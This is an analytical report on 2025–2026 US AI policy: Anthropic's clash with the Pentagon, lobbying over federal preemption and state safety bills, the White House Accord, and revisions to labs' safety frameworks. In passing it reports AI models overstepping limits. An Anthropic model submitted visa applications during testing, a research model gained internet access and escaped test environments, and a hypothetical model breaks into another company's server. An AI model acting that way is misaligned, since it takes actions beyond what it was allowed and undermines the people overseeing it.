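OpenAI faced similar but milder pressure, including the delayed release and the changes that Altman mentioned in July. There is no public record of a comparable export order against OpenAI. OpenAI may have cooperated earlier, or its models may have worried officials less, so the different treatment doesn't prove that the administration was biased against Anthropic.

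### Punishment, security or bargaining

The government may have acted against Anthropic to punish it for criticism, to address security concerns or to get better contract terms. The evidence suggests that the mix of motives was different for each action.

**Security** best explains the decision to stop using Claude in military systems. Every side, including Anthropic, agreed that the department could stop using it. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses. A commander could reasonably want to know that the software will work and that no one will have to call the supplier first. Michael said that in December Anthropic had suggested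 the department could call to request exceptions.

Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, answered that the department could simply stop buying from a company it didn't trust. Swingle replied that the department had to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government also argued that ordinary purchasing rules wouldn't keep Claude out of contractors' work. That is a fair reason to do more than cancel a contract, but Lin found that Michael's memo never mentioned it.

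The government's other behavior weakens the security explanation. Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to keep supplying Claude. By April, news outlets were reporting that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Anthropic's Mythos model. Officials wouldn't normally seek more help from a company they believed might secretly sabotage them.

**Bargaining** describes the negotiations well. Hegseth set a deadline for agreeing to one contract term and backed it with two threats. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael sent Amodei draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." He seems to have thought a deal could still resolve the designation. A contract with Anthropic would also have helped the department hold other AI companies to the same clause.

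However, a bargaining strategy would have left room for a deal. Trump announced that the government "will not do business with them again", and Hegseth called his decision final. **Punishment** better explains these statements and the breadth of the orders. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal", and the government later conceded that he had no legal authority for his boycott. Lin concluded that officials might have made a quiet deal after punishing the company in public, which would make punishment and bargaining compatible.

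The June export controls look more like security policy, because officials were responding to a specific flaw, also intervened in OpenAI's release, and lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards. Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026) reports that on June 19, a week after the order, Trump said he didn't see Anthropic as a security threat and that it had "behaved very responsibly". He would have had little reason to praise the company then if his administration were intent on punishing it.

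The earlier dispute may still have affected how quickly officials resorted to an order. They also got early access to Anthropic's future models, which went beyond addressing the original flaw. That could be both sensible security policy and successful bargaining.

### The cost of refusing

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the $200 million ceiling of its defense agreement. More than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns. One partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which had no role in the dispute.

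Lin's injunction prevented the worst of this, so the estimate was never fully tested. Refusing also had some commercial benefits. Amodei told staff that the public saw Anthropic as "the heroes" and that its app had reached second place in the App Store. He said publicly that the designation wouldn't affect the "vast majority" of customers. A small company that depends on defense contracts would have found it much harder to refuse.

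Lin's findings suggest that the public quarrel made Anthropic's punishment worse, so another company may do better by refusing quietly. But under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, even a quiet refusal can be enough for a designation. Henderson warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

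At a July hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether canceling a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer wouldn't answer yes or no. A contractor that heard this exchange would have good reason to be careful about what it said in public.

The companies responded cautiously. TechNet and other technology trade associations filed briefs supporting Anthropic, and employees of OpenAI and Google did so in their personal capacities. The D.C. Circuit's docket lists no brief from a rival AI lab.

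Fear of retaliation is hard to measure because a company that keeps quiet leaves little evidence of its reasons. Anthropic kept speaking, and the D.C. Circuit noted in April that the company hadn't shown that the dispute had stopped it from doing so.

Anthropic also kept working with the government. During the negotiations, Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. In April Anthropic briefed officials at several agencies about Mythos before making it available outside the company, and Amodei talked with senior White House officials about working together on it. The company paid for work to secure critical software for national security customers, and its lobbying grew rapidly.

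The administration needed this cooperation because Mythos was useful for finding and fixing security flaws. That probably gave Anthropic some protection that a company with a more easily replaced product wouldn't have. But Anthropic still didn't get back into defense contracting, where the department continued to want the one clause the company had refused.

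## Lobbying over AI safety laws

A safety law would bind every lab, unlike a canceled contract or an export order, which affects one company at a time. The labs' leaders have asked Congress for such a law on and off since 2023. Most of their companies have also asked for preemption of state AI laws, but have often been vaguer about which federal rules should replace them.

### From licensing to preemption

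Sam Altman made the best-known request for AI regulation on May 16, 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that AI could go "quite wrong" and proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models. The agency could revoke the license of a company that broke its safety standards. Altman also favored independent audits.

The New York Times' *Emboldened by Trump, A.I. Companies Lobby for Fewer Rules* describes how the industry's requests changed after the 2024 election. In the weeks around the March 2025 deadline for comments on the AI Action Plan, Meta, Google, OpenAI and others asked the administration to block state AI laws.

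OpenAI's submission proposed a voluntary arrangement in which labs that worked with the federal government on security testing would get protection from state rules on frontier models. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before a company released a model.

Altman had already asked for federal rules in 2023, but dropping his call for licensing was a reversal. A lower estimate of the risk is hard to accept as the explanation, because models had become more capable in the meantime. States had also begun writing their own safety bills, so labs could now hope that federal action would replace state rules as well as add new ones. The new president, meanwhile, didn't want a licensing agency.

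### The fight in Congress and the states

In May 2025 the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. OpenAI and Google wanted such a ban. Dario Amodei publicly opposed it because Congress had no federal law to replace the state laws. Senators tried to save the moratorium by tying it to federal broadband money, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Supporters tried and failed to revive it that fall through the annual defense bill.

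*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) links the Senate's decision to the super PAC spending that followed, much of it aimed at getting preemption from a friendlier Congress.

Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025. The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, directed the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states that kept them. Both Republican and Democratic states kept legislating (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

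The administration could still discourage individual bills. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia sponsored a frontier AI bill that the White House called "unfixable". The bill died in the state Senate after the administration sent a letter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then won a state Senate seat, defeating the incumbent. The letter probably mattered more in Utah, where Republicans dominate, than it would have in California or New York.

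In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would preempt state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill based on the draft. The bill would require outside evaluators to assess labs for catastrophic risk. As of early December, Congress had not passed this or any other bill that would override state AI safety laws.

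The labs that wanted preemption have asked for it for almost two years without getting it, even with the president on their side. This is good evidence that they can't get whatever they want in Washington. They have also avoided binding federal safety rules over the same period, although Congress might not have passed any even if the labs hadn't lobbied.

### Three state bills

State legislatures have gone further than Congress. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, to be able to shut a model down, and to hire outside auditors every year from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than SB 53, but the final version is similar.

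The table summarizes letters and public statements by the companies or their leaders. A dash marks a company with no well-documented position of its own.

| | SB 1047 (California, 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed it; wanted federal rules instead | Didn't endorse it; asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements | Welcomed the final law; later presented it as a possible federal standard |
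| Anthropic | Asked for no new state agency and less enforcement before harm occurs; then judged that the benefits likely outweighed the costs | Endorsed it, while preferring a federal standard | Co-founder Jack Clark called an early version too broad; the company welcomed the final law |
| Google | Opposed it | – | – |
| Meta | Opposed it; objected to the burden on developers of open models | Welcomed it after Newsom signed it | Opposed the bill through the AI Alliance, an industry group it co-founded |
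| xAI | Elon Musk said California should probably pass it | – | – |
| **What became law** | Nothing, because of the veto | Published safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protections; no compulsory outside audits | Similar duties; no ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, which the legislature had passed; much lower fines |

The companies' support generally grew as the bills became weaker. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) found that late amendments also narrowed who could claim whistleblower protection. The final text mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who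 found a dangerous flaw while doing other work might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

A bill can impose meaningful obligations even if an AI company endorses it. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, made companies' public commitments enforceable and required them to report serious incidents to California. Anthropic's endorsement also helped the bill because it came before passage, while the decision was still open. Meta welcomed the law after the governor had signed it, when doing so required little of the company.

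Anthropic hasn't consistently supported strict rules either. In 2024, its requests helped remove a proposed regulator from California's SB 1047 and limit the state's power to sue when no one had yet been hurt. In 2026, Amodei asked for a federal agency with more power than the regulator dropped from the California bill.

### What the labs asked for in June 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic published proposals for federal AI legislation eight days apart in June 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) critiqued OpenAI's plan and found that it described the preemption of state laws in far more detail than the tests, risk thresholds and assessors it relied on. If Congress enacted preemption first, it would override state laws before the federal system meant to replace them existed.

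Anthropic's call for mandatory testing went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Under the proposal, the government could block risky models, and labs would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. Each lab would also have to hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to it, The Decoder reported. A rating and assignment system would stop labs from shopping for the most lenient evaluator.

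Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says Congress shouldn't preempt state law unless it passes a federal law "at least as strong as the framework we are proposing today". Readers can check the bill Anthropic later circulated against that standard.

### The leaked Anthropic bill

On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had given to a small number of congressional offices. A spokesperson confirmed it and said it represented the June proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the draft, stopping a dangerous model would take several steps:

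1. **Evaluation.** An outside evaluator registered with the Commerce Department examines the lab and its models. The lab may pay the evaluator, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.
2. **Warning.** If the evaluator finds an imminent risk of a kind the bill covers, it must tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
3. **Petition.** The department asks a federal court to block the model. It must show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.
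4. **Decision.** The court decides without deferring to the department or the evaluator, and it must consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, users and the public.

Suppose an evaluator concludes that a model could help someone build a weapon that kills 10,000 people, but knows of nobody trying to build one. The possible harm is 200 times the threshold, but the department might lose because it couldn't prove the risk was imminent. If it waited for evidence of a plot, the model might already be in use by the time it acted. A model that seemed likely to cause $900 million in damage and injure nobody wouldn't qualify.

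The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, but would leave child safety laws in place.

Safety advocates quickly attacked Anthropic's bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, largely because evaluators wouldn't need a license or have to meet any standard. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Nathan Calvin of Encode said the bill made him "viscerally angry". He pointed out that a court would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available.

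Nat Purser of AVERI objected that the rules couldn't adapt. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so strengthening the rules would take another act of Congress. Hashim did find some improvements over the FRONTIER Act, including better provisions on labs' security and on AI that automates AI research.

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the criticism in a long post that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduces. His main replies were:

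- **Preemption.** Anthropic wants it to be "narrow, even scalpel-like". The draft left child protection, whistleblower laws and common-law liability to the states, but its language was "not precise enough". Anthropic would revise it to give states a clearer role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model.
- **Blocking models.** The power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, though the bar can't be so high that the government never uses it. The government would also keep its export controls and national security powers.
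- **Thresholds.** The figures of $1 billion and 50 people came from California law, and it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them.
- **Missing ideas.** The draft didn't include everything Anthropic wanted. Some of Amodei's newer proposals weren't ready to become legislative language.

Mowshowitz, a writer on AI risk, replied that courts can weigh costs and benefits in ordinary workplace safety cases, but a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He thought the government should be able to take a model down first and argue afterward. He acknowledged that officials could abuse this power, and said the export controls on Fable 5 were already a crude version of it.

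Critics and Cimino also disagreed about whether the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. Considering federal and state powers separately resolves much of the disagreement. If Congress had passed the draft before June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could still have sent his letter about Fable 5, because the draft did not change export controls. The draft would also have added a slow federal process for stopping dangerous models. But state legislatures and courts could no longer have suspended a model because of catastrophic risk.

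Cimino's explanation doesn't account for the evaluators. The rating and assignment system was already in the June framework, so Anthropic had had time to draft it. The leaked text would have let a lab choose and pay an evaluator that had certified itself, which fell short of the standard Anthropic had set for preemption four months earlier.

After its disputes with the Defense and Commerce Departments, Anthropic had an obvious reason to want courts involved. It could sincerely want safety rules and still fear giving officials a quick way to stop its products. Hashim and Mowshowitz both think the company put self-protection first, and the detailed limits on blocking support their view. Self-protection is a weaker explanation for the lax rules for evaluators, since stricter rules wouldn't have given officials much more power to retaliate. The lax rules may have been a concession to members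 of Congress who dislike regulation. Cimino said the company had to address those members' concerns.

### Amodei's proposals for pacing AI

The draft looked especially weak because Amodei had just publicly asked for much more. On September 12, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) recounts that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) found little urgency in Washington. Later that month, the labs signed a voluntary accord with Trump. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was still circulating the weaker bill in September.

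On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation built on five principles:

- **Risk assessments** for every frontier model once training or internal use begins, since a model can escape control or be stolen before its release.
- **Testing and audits** by government agencies or by third parties that they license. The government could block a release or a training run.
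- **Embedded evaluators** who work inside labs with access like an employee's, much as bank examiners work inside banks.
- **A speed limit** on AI that improves AI. A lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
- **Pacing** through capability thresholds. An agency would hold back a model that had become too capable for its safeguards.

Parekh, the source for most of these details, calls the combination of testing and pacing "close to a license to train". Amodei's position had become roughly what Altman asked for in 2023, but it went further by letting the government intervene before a model was finished.

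The essay also differs sharply from the leaked bill.

| | June framework | Leaked draft bill | November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Independent, with ratings and assignment | Registered, but with no license or standards; the lab may pay | Agencies or licensed third parties, plus evaluators inside labs |
| Stopping a model | Government authority to block risky models | Court order on proof of imminent catastrophic risk | An agency could block training or release through a defined process |
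| State laws | Override only with a federal law at least as strong | Override of state frontier AI laws | Mainly a federal floor that states can exceed |

Anthropic hasn't published a bill based on the November column, so the leaked draft is better evidence of what its lobbyists have asked for, while the column shows what its chief executive says he wants. The column came six weeks after the backlash, so the criticism may have pushed Anthropic toward stronger proposals, but Amodei's September essay shows that he was already moving that way.

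Other chief executives sounded supportive but endorsed much less. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Altman and Greg Brockman published their own essay the same day, calling for shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass humans, with labs proving their safeguards before passing each new limit. Altman and Brockman gave the government no role, Parekh notes, and proposed no waiting period or enforcement. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed British Prime Minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, said there was "no path forward without regulation". None of these statements commits a company to a particular bill, and VandeHei and Allen quote no response from Meta or xAI.

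Critics who want stronger rules also had complaints. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei mostly asserts, without arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

David Sacks, a member of Trump's circle, responded that the plan was obvious "regulatory capture". According to Fortune, he had already said in August that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driver's licenses. He argued more specifically that testing and audits are fixed costs that large labs can absorb but the makers of small custom models can't.

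The argument depends on who has to comply. Suppose the rules cost each company $10 million a year. A lab with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it, while a startup with $50 million would spend 20 percent. But SB 53's main requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for whom the same cost would be less than 2 percent. A federal law could use a similar cutoff, but it would miss dangerous models from smaller companies. Safety advocates have long raised this risk about models that anyone can download and modify.

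### One federal standard or many state laws

The strongest argument for a single federal standard is that a lab trains one model and offers it in every state, so if California bans a training method, people in Texas lose the resulting model too, even though they can't vote in California. Federal agencies also have classified intelligence about weapons and cyberattacks that state regulators generally can't see. The industry adds that 50 sets of rules would slow American companies and help China. Congress has accepted similar arguments before. Cimino cites the Atomic Energy Act, which makes nuclear safety mainly a federal responsibility, and federal rules for high-risk medical devices.

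The risk of conflicting state rules is smaller for frontier safety than for AI in general. The hundreds of state AI bills cover subjects as different as hiring, deepfakes and chatbots for children. Hashim names only three state laws on frontier AI that the leaked draft would override, and New York amended its law to resemble California's. New York requires labs to report a safety incident within 72 hours, and California requires a report within 15 days in most cases. A lab that meets New York's deadline with a sufficiently complete report can send the same information to California.

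The best argument for state AI safety laws is that California and New York have already made labs disclose their safety plans, while Congress has discussed AI safety since at least 2023 without passing a comprehensive law. States can also correct mistakes faster than Congress and try different approaches. Their laws give labs a reason to support a federal law, since a company with no state rules to escape might prefer no rules at all. If Congress overrode the states with a weak standard, it would remove that incentive.

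The boundary between federal and state law would also be hard to draw. Many proposals would spare "generally applicable" state laws, meaning those that don't single out AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* gives the example of a 2024 law against copying an artist's voice by any technological means, which doesn't single out AI but was passed because of it. It is unclear how a court would classify such a law, so a federal override meant to end legal uncertainty could lead to years of lawsuits.

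On balance, the argument for national rules is strong, but it gives much less support for removing state laws first. Congress could set a federal minimum and let states exceed it, as Amodei now proposes. If Congress insists on overriding state laws, a time limit like the three years in the Obernolte-Trahan draft would reduce the damage from a weak federal law. An override that took effect in 2027 would end in 2030, and states could then act again unless Congress extended it.

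### Favoring preemption and strict rules at once

A company can consistently support both strict federal AI safety rules and a federal override of state laws. If the federal rules are stricter than any state's, replacing the state laws makes the public safer and compliance simpler. That reasoning no longer applies if the company accepts the override without the strict rules, so the most useful evidence of its position is what it does when only one of the two is available.

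In 2025 Congress considered overriding state AI laws without setting a federal safety standard. Anthropic opposed this, while OpenAI and Google wanted a federal ban on state AI regulation. Anthropic's opposition counts heavily in its favor, but its record is weakened by its leaked bill, which combined an override of state laws with rules weaker than the company's own framework.

OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 and asked for federal preemption of state laws in exchange for voluntary testing, but by mid-2026 it was backing state safety legislation in New York and Illinois. Its support for state bills while Congress is deadlocked suggests that it will accept some rules without preemption. Still, its June proposal was most specific about overriding state laws, and its president was helping to fund a super PAC that attacked a sponsor of the RAISE Act.

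Google and Meta have said less about what a strict federal law should contain, so their requests for preemption are harder to defend as part of a plan for stronger rules. Any of the four companies could help settle whether its request is part of such a plan by promising to oppose every preemption bill that lacks specific testing and enforcement requirements, and by publishing the legislative text it gives to Congress.

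### Whether companies traded safety for energy

OpenAI and Google each made requests about both energy and AI safety laws in their March 2025 submissions. Axios reported that Meta lobbied on both AI transparency and energy infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. The White House's legislative recommendations of March 2026 also combined the subjects, covering preemption, faster permitting and protection for electricity customers.

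No public evidence shows that a company softened its position on safety law to get power or permits, or that officials asked one to. Making requests on both subjects in one document does not amount to a trade. The clearest proposed exchange was OpenAI's offer of voluntary security testing in return for relief from state laws, not for electricity.

The events of 2025 don't look much like an energy deal either. Congress passed the tax and spending law without the moratorium that some companies wanted, and the industry lost the wind and solar credits it had belatedly tried to save. Three weeks later, Trump signed the order on data center permits, which could benefit Anthropic as much as OpenAI, even though Anthropic had just campaigned against the moratorium. In his December order, Trump also told his advisers not to recommend overriding most state laws on data center infrastructure, which kept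 that issue largely separate from preemption.

A private understanding is still possible, and it might leave no public record. But general permitting rules would be a poor reward for one company's cooperation, because its rivals can use them too. A trade would more likely involve something the government can give to a single lab, such as a lease on federal land or help in a lawsuit. Investigators would therefore do best to compare the timing of such decisions with changes in that lab's position on safety bills.

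## Voluntary safety commitments and political ties

AI companies still write most of their own safety rules and can usually change them without anyone's permission. Since January 2025, the labs have dropped some safety commitments and added others while their leaders courted or fought the Trump administration. They made the most prominent new commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with the president.

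### What the Accord commits companies to

Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Accord on September 29, 2026, the day of a White House lunch about AI. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The Accord is about the frontier models companies train now. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence," the term in the Accord's title, is Trump's preferred name for AI.

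Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of controls and auditing that companies should set up:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. It looks for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that models don't hack into systems or access them in unintended ways.
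2. **An internal team.** Staff check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the controls work.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the teams running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and make sure that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The Accord's only statement on future laws is that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

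If a model escapes its test environment and breaks into another company's server, the controls should detect it, the internal team should find out why the barrier failed, the auditor should check the repair, and the committee should hear about it all. But the four layers don't require the company to stop training or tell the public. If the committee ignores the problem, the Accord gives nobody outside the company the power to act.

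TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) points out other gaps in the Accord: it sets no penalties, had no deadlines when the companies signed it, and appears to let companies choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. The fourth layer may be weakest where a founder controls the company. Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so the directors who oversee its safety work depend on him for their seats.

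*'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) relays reports by Semafor and Politico that Zuckerberg also came up with the idea for the Accord, from a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg discussed it with Huang and sent around a draft, and Huang gathered support among the lunch guests. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials helped shape the text. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but their companies didn't sign.

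### The 2023 commitments

The Biden White House announced a similar voluntary agreement in July 2023. Comparing the agreements gives some idea of what changed between the two administrations.

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signers | Seven companies at first, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta; Nvidia joined that September; xAI didn't sign | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia |
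| Outside checks | Outside experts help test models before release | An outside auditor assesses the company's controls |
| Board oversight | None | A committee of independent directors |
| Published results | Public reports on models' abilities, limits and risks | None required |
| Sharing information | With governments and other companies | Regular meetings among the companies on standards |
| Theft of models | Investment in security for unreleased models | Not specifically covered |
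| Penalties | None | None |
| Future laws | Promises last until similar regulations take effect | "May make sense" over time |

The Accord provides stronger oversight inside the company than the 2023 commitments did, because a board committee that receives an auditor's reports would find it harder to claim later that it had not been warned. The 2023 commitments gave outsiders more to check, since anyone could compare a company's published report with how the model behaved.

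In Seoul in May 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they had set in advance. That promise is stronger than any in either document, and the Accord has no such thresholds.

The 2023 commitments also led to a binding requirement three months later, when Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), he then signed an order on June 2, 2026, without a public ceremony, that set up a voluntary government review of advanced models before release. The administration had therefore moved some way back toward safety checks, though only voluntary ones, almost four months before the Accord.

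### A "start" or the whole answer

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. David Sacks, his AI adviser, wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) read this as treating the job as done and contrasted it with Amodei's comment that the Accord was only "a start".

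Zuckerberg also called it "a start", so using the phrase doesn't show that a signer wants a law. Amodei's other statements are more informative. He had called for slower AI development 17 days earlier, and he told reporters at the White House that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Trump seemed to consider the question settled. He had promised that morning not to support calls for "guardrails". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

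On October 4 Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) says the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would head it. According to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, and *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that this incident prompted the task force's first "action". By October 16 the task force had adopted a charter, started a 120-day clock and told labs to report incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

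On December 3, officials met with the six signers and agreed on deadlines, which the Accord had lacked. By December 31, the companies are to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for their technical controls. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. They will only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by that date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

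These deadlines are in an awkward order, because each company must hire an auditor a month before it needs minimum standards for the auditor to apply. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work and that the promises remain voluntary. None of the deadlines had passed by early December, so it's too soon to judge whether the signers will comply. Still, the government is more involved than the Accord called for, and the officials at the meeting included Emil Michael, who had led the Defense Department's side of its dispute with Anthropic.

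### Four changes to companies' own rules

A company's published safety framework sets out the tests and safeguards its models need before further training or release. Two of the changes below are to such frameworks. Google changed its broader AI principles, and OpenAI's 2026 changes also included stopping work already under way.

| Change | Old rule | New rule | Stated reason | Political events nearby |
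|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, February 4, 2025 | No AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms | No list of banned uses; human oversight and respect for international law and human rights | Global competition, which democracies should lead | Trump's inauguration 15 days earlier, to which Google gave $1 million |
| OpenAI, April 15, 2025 | No exception for what rivals do | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Its own safeguards would then do less to reduce the overall risk | Stargate 12 weeks earlier; request for preemption one month earlier |
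| Anthropic, February 24, 2026 | Pause training if safeguards fall behind | Delay only in narrower circumstances; regular public risk reports | Rivals' progress, unclear test results and little federal interest in safety | Hegseth's ultimatum the same day |
| OpenAI, August to November 2026 | Safeguards mostly required before release | No live internet access in frontier training; reviews before staff use as well as release | Models getting out of test environments | The Accord, during the second pause |

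Google made its weapons pledge in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyze drone footage. When Demis Hassabis and James Manyika announced that Google was dropping the pledge, they wrote that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. Other labs had begun to allow more military use while Biden was in office, so the change may not have been the gesture to the new president that its timing suggests. OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and Meta opened its models to American defense agencies the day before the 2024 election. By February 2025, Google's pledge was a disadvantage in a growing market. That July the Defense Department gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each.

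OpenAI's clause rests on an argument about marginal risk, the harm that one more unsafe model adds. If criminals can already get help with a weapon from a rival's model, they gain little when OpenAI's model gives the same help. OpenAI said it would adjust its safeguards only if it first confirmed that the risks had really changed, announced the adjustment publicly, and kept its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The main objection is that every lab can reason this way. If a careless lab releases a dangerous model, a second could weaken its safeguards in response, and a third could then cite both to justify weakening its own.

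Politics is a weak explanation for OpenAI's clause, because Anthropic, the company furthest from the administration, had adopted much the same exception six months earlier. Anthropic's October 2024 policy, published before Trump was elected, said the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection.

Anthropic made a larger change in 2026, when it weakened its commitment to pause training. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, the company had promised to pause if its safety measures couldn't keep up with its models. Under the new version, Anthropic would delay development only if its leaders judged both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The new version also separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should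 do. Anthropic promised to be more open about risk by publishing a safety roadmap, as well as risk reports every few months. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping training wouldn't help anyone.

Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline on the day Anthropic published this policy, the closest in timing of the four coincidences. Neither is likely to have caused the other. A policy revision of this size takes much longer than a day to write, and this one didn't end the limits on military use that Hegseth wanted Anthropic to drop.

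OpenAI's 2026 changes mostly made its rules stricter. On August 18, according to Axios, the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, in training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. Rugaber and colleagues report that the company halted the rollout of a new model on September 28. Altman told CNBC the next day that pacing the company's progress "includes sometimes not training a model".

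The new rules address the harm a model can do before anyone outside OpenAI uses it. Under them, the company trains its frontier models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the barriers meant to contain them. A central system can stop a model's output during a training job within 35 seconds of an order. Each model also needs a safety case, an evidence-based argument that it is safe enough for its next stage. OpenAI's 2025 framework had required safeguards during development only for the most dangerous category of model.

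The Accord can't explain the pauses, because OpenAI announced the first six weeks before the White House lunch and began the second pause nine days before it.

### Did political ties cause the changes?

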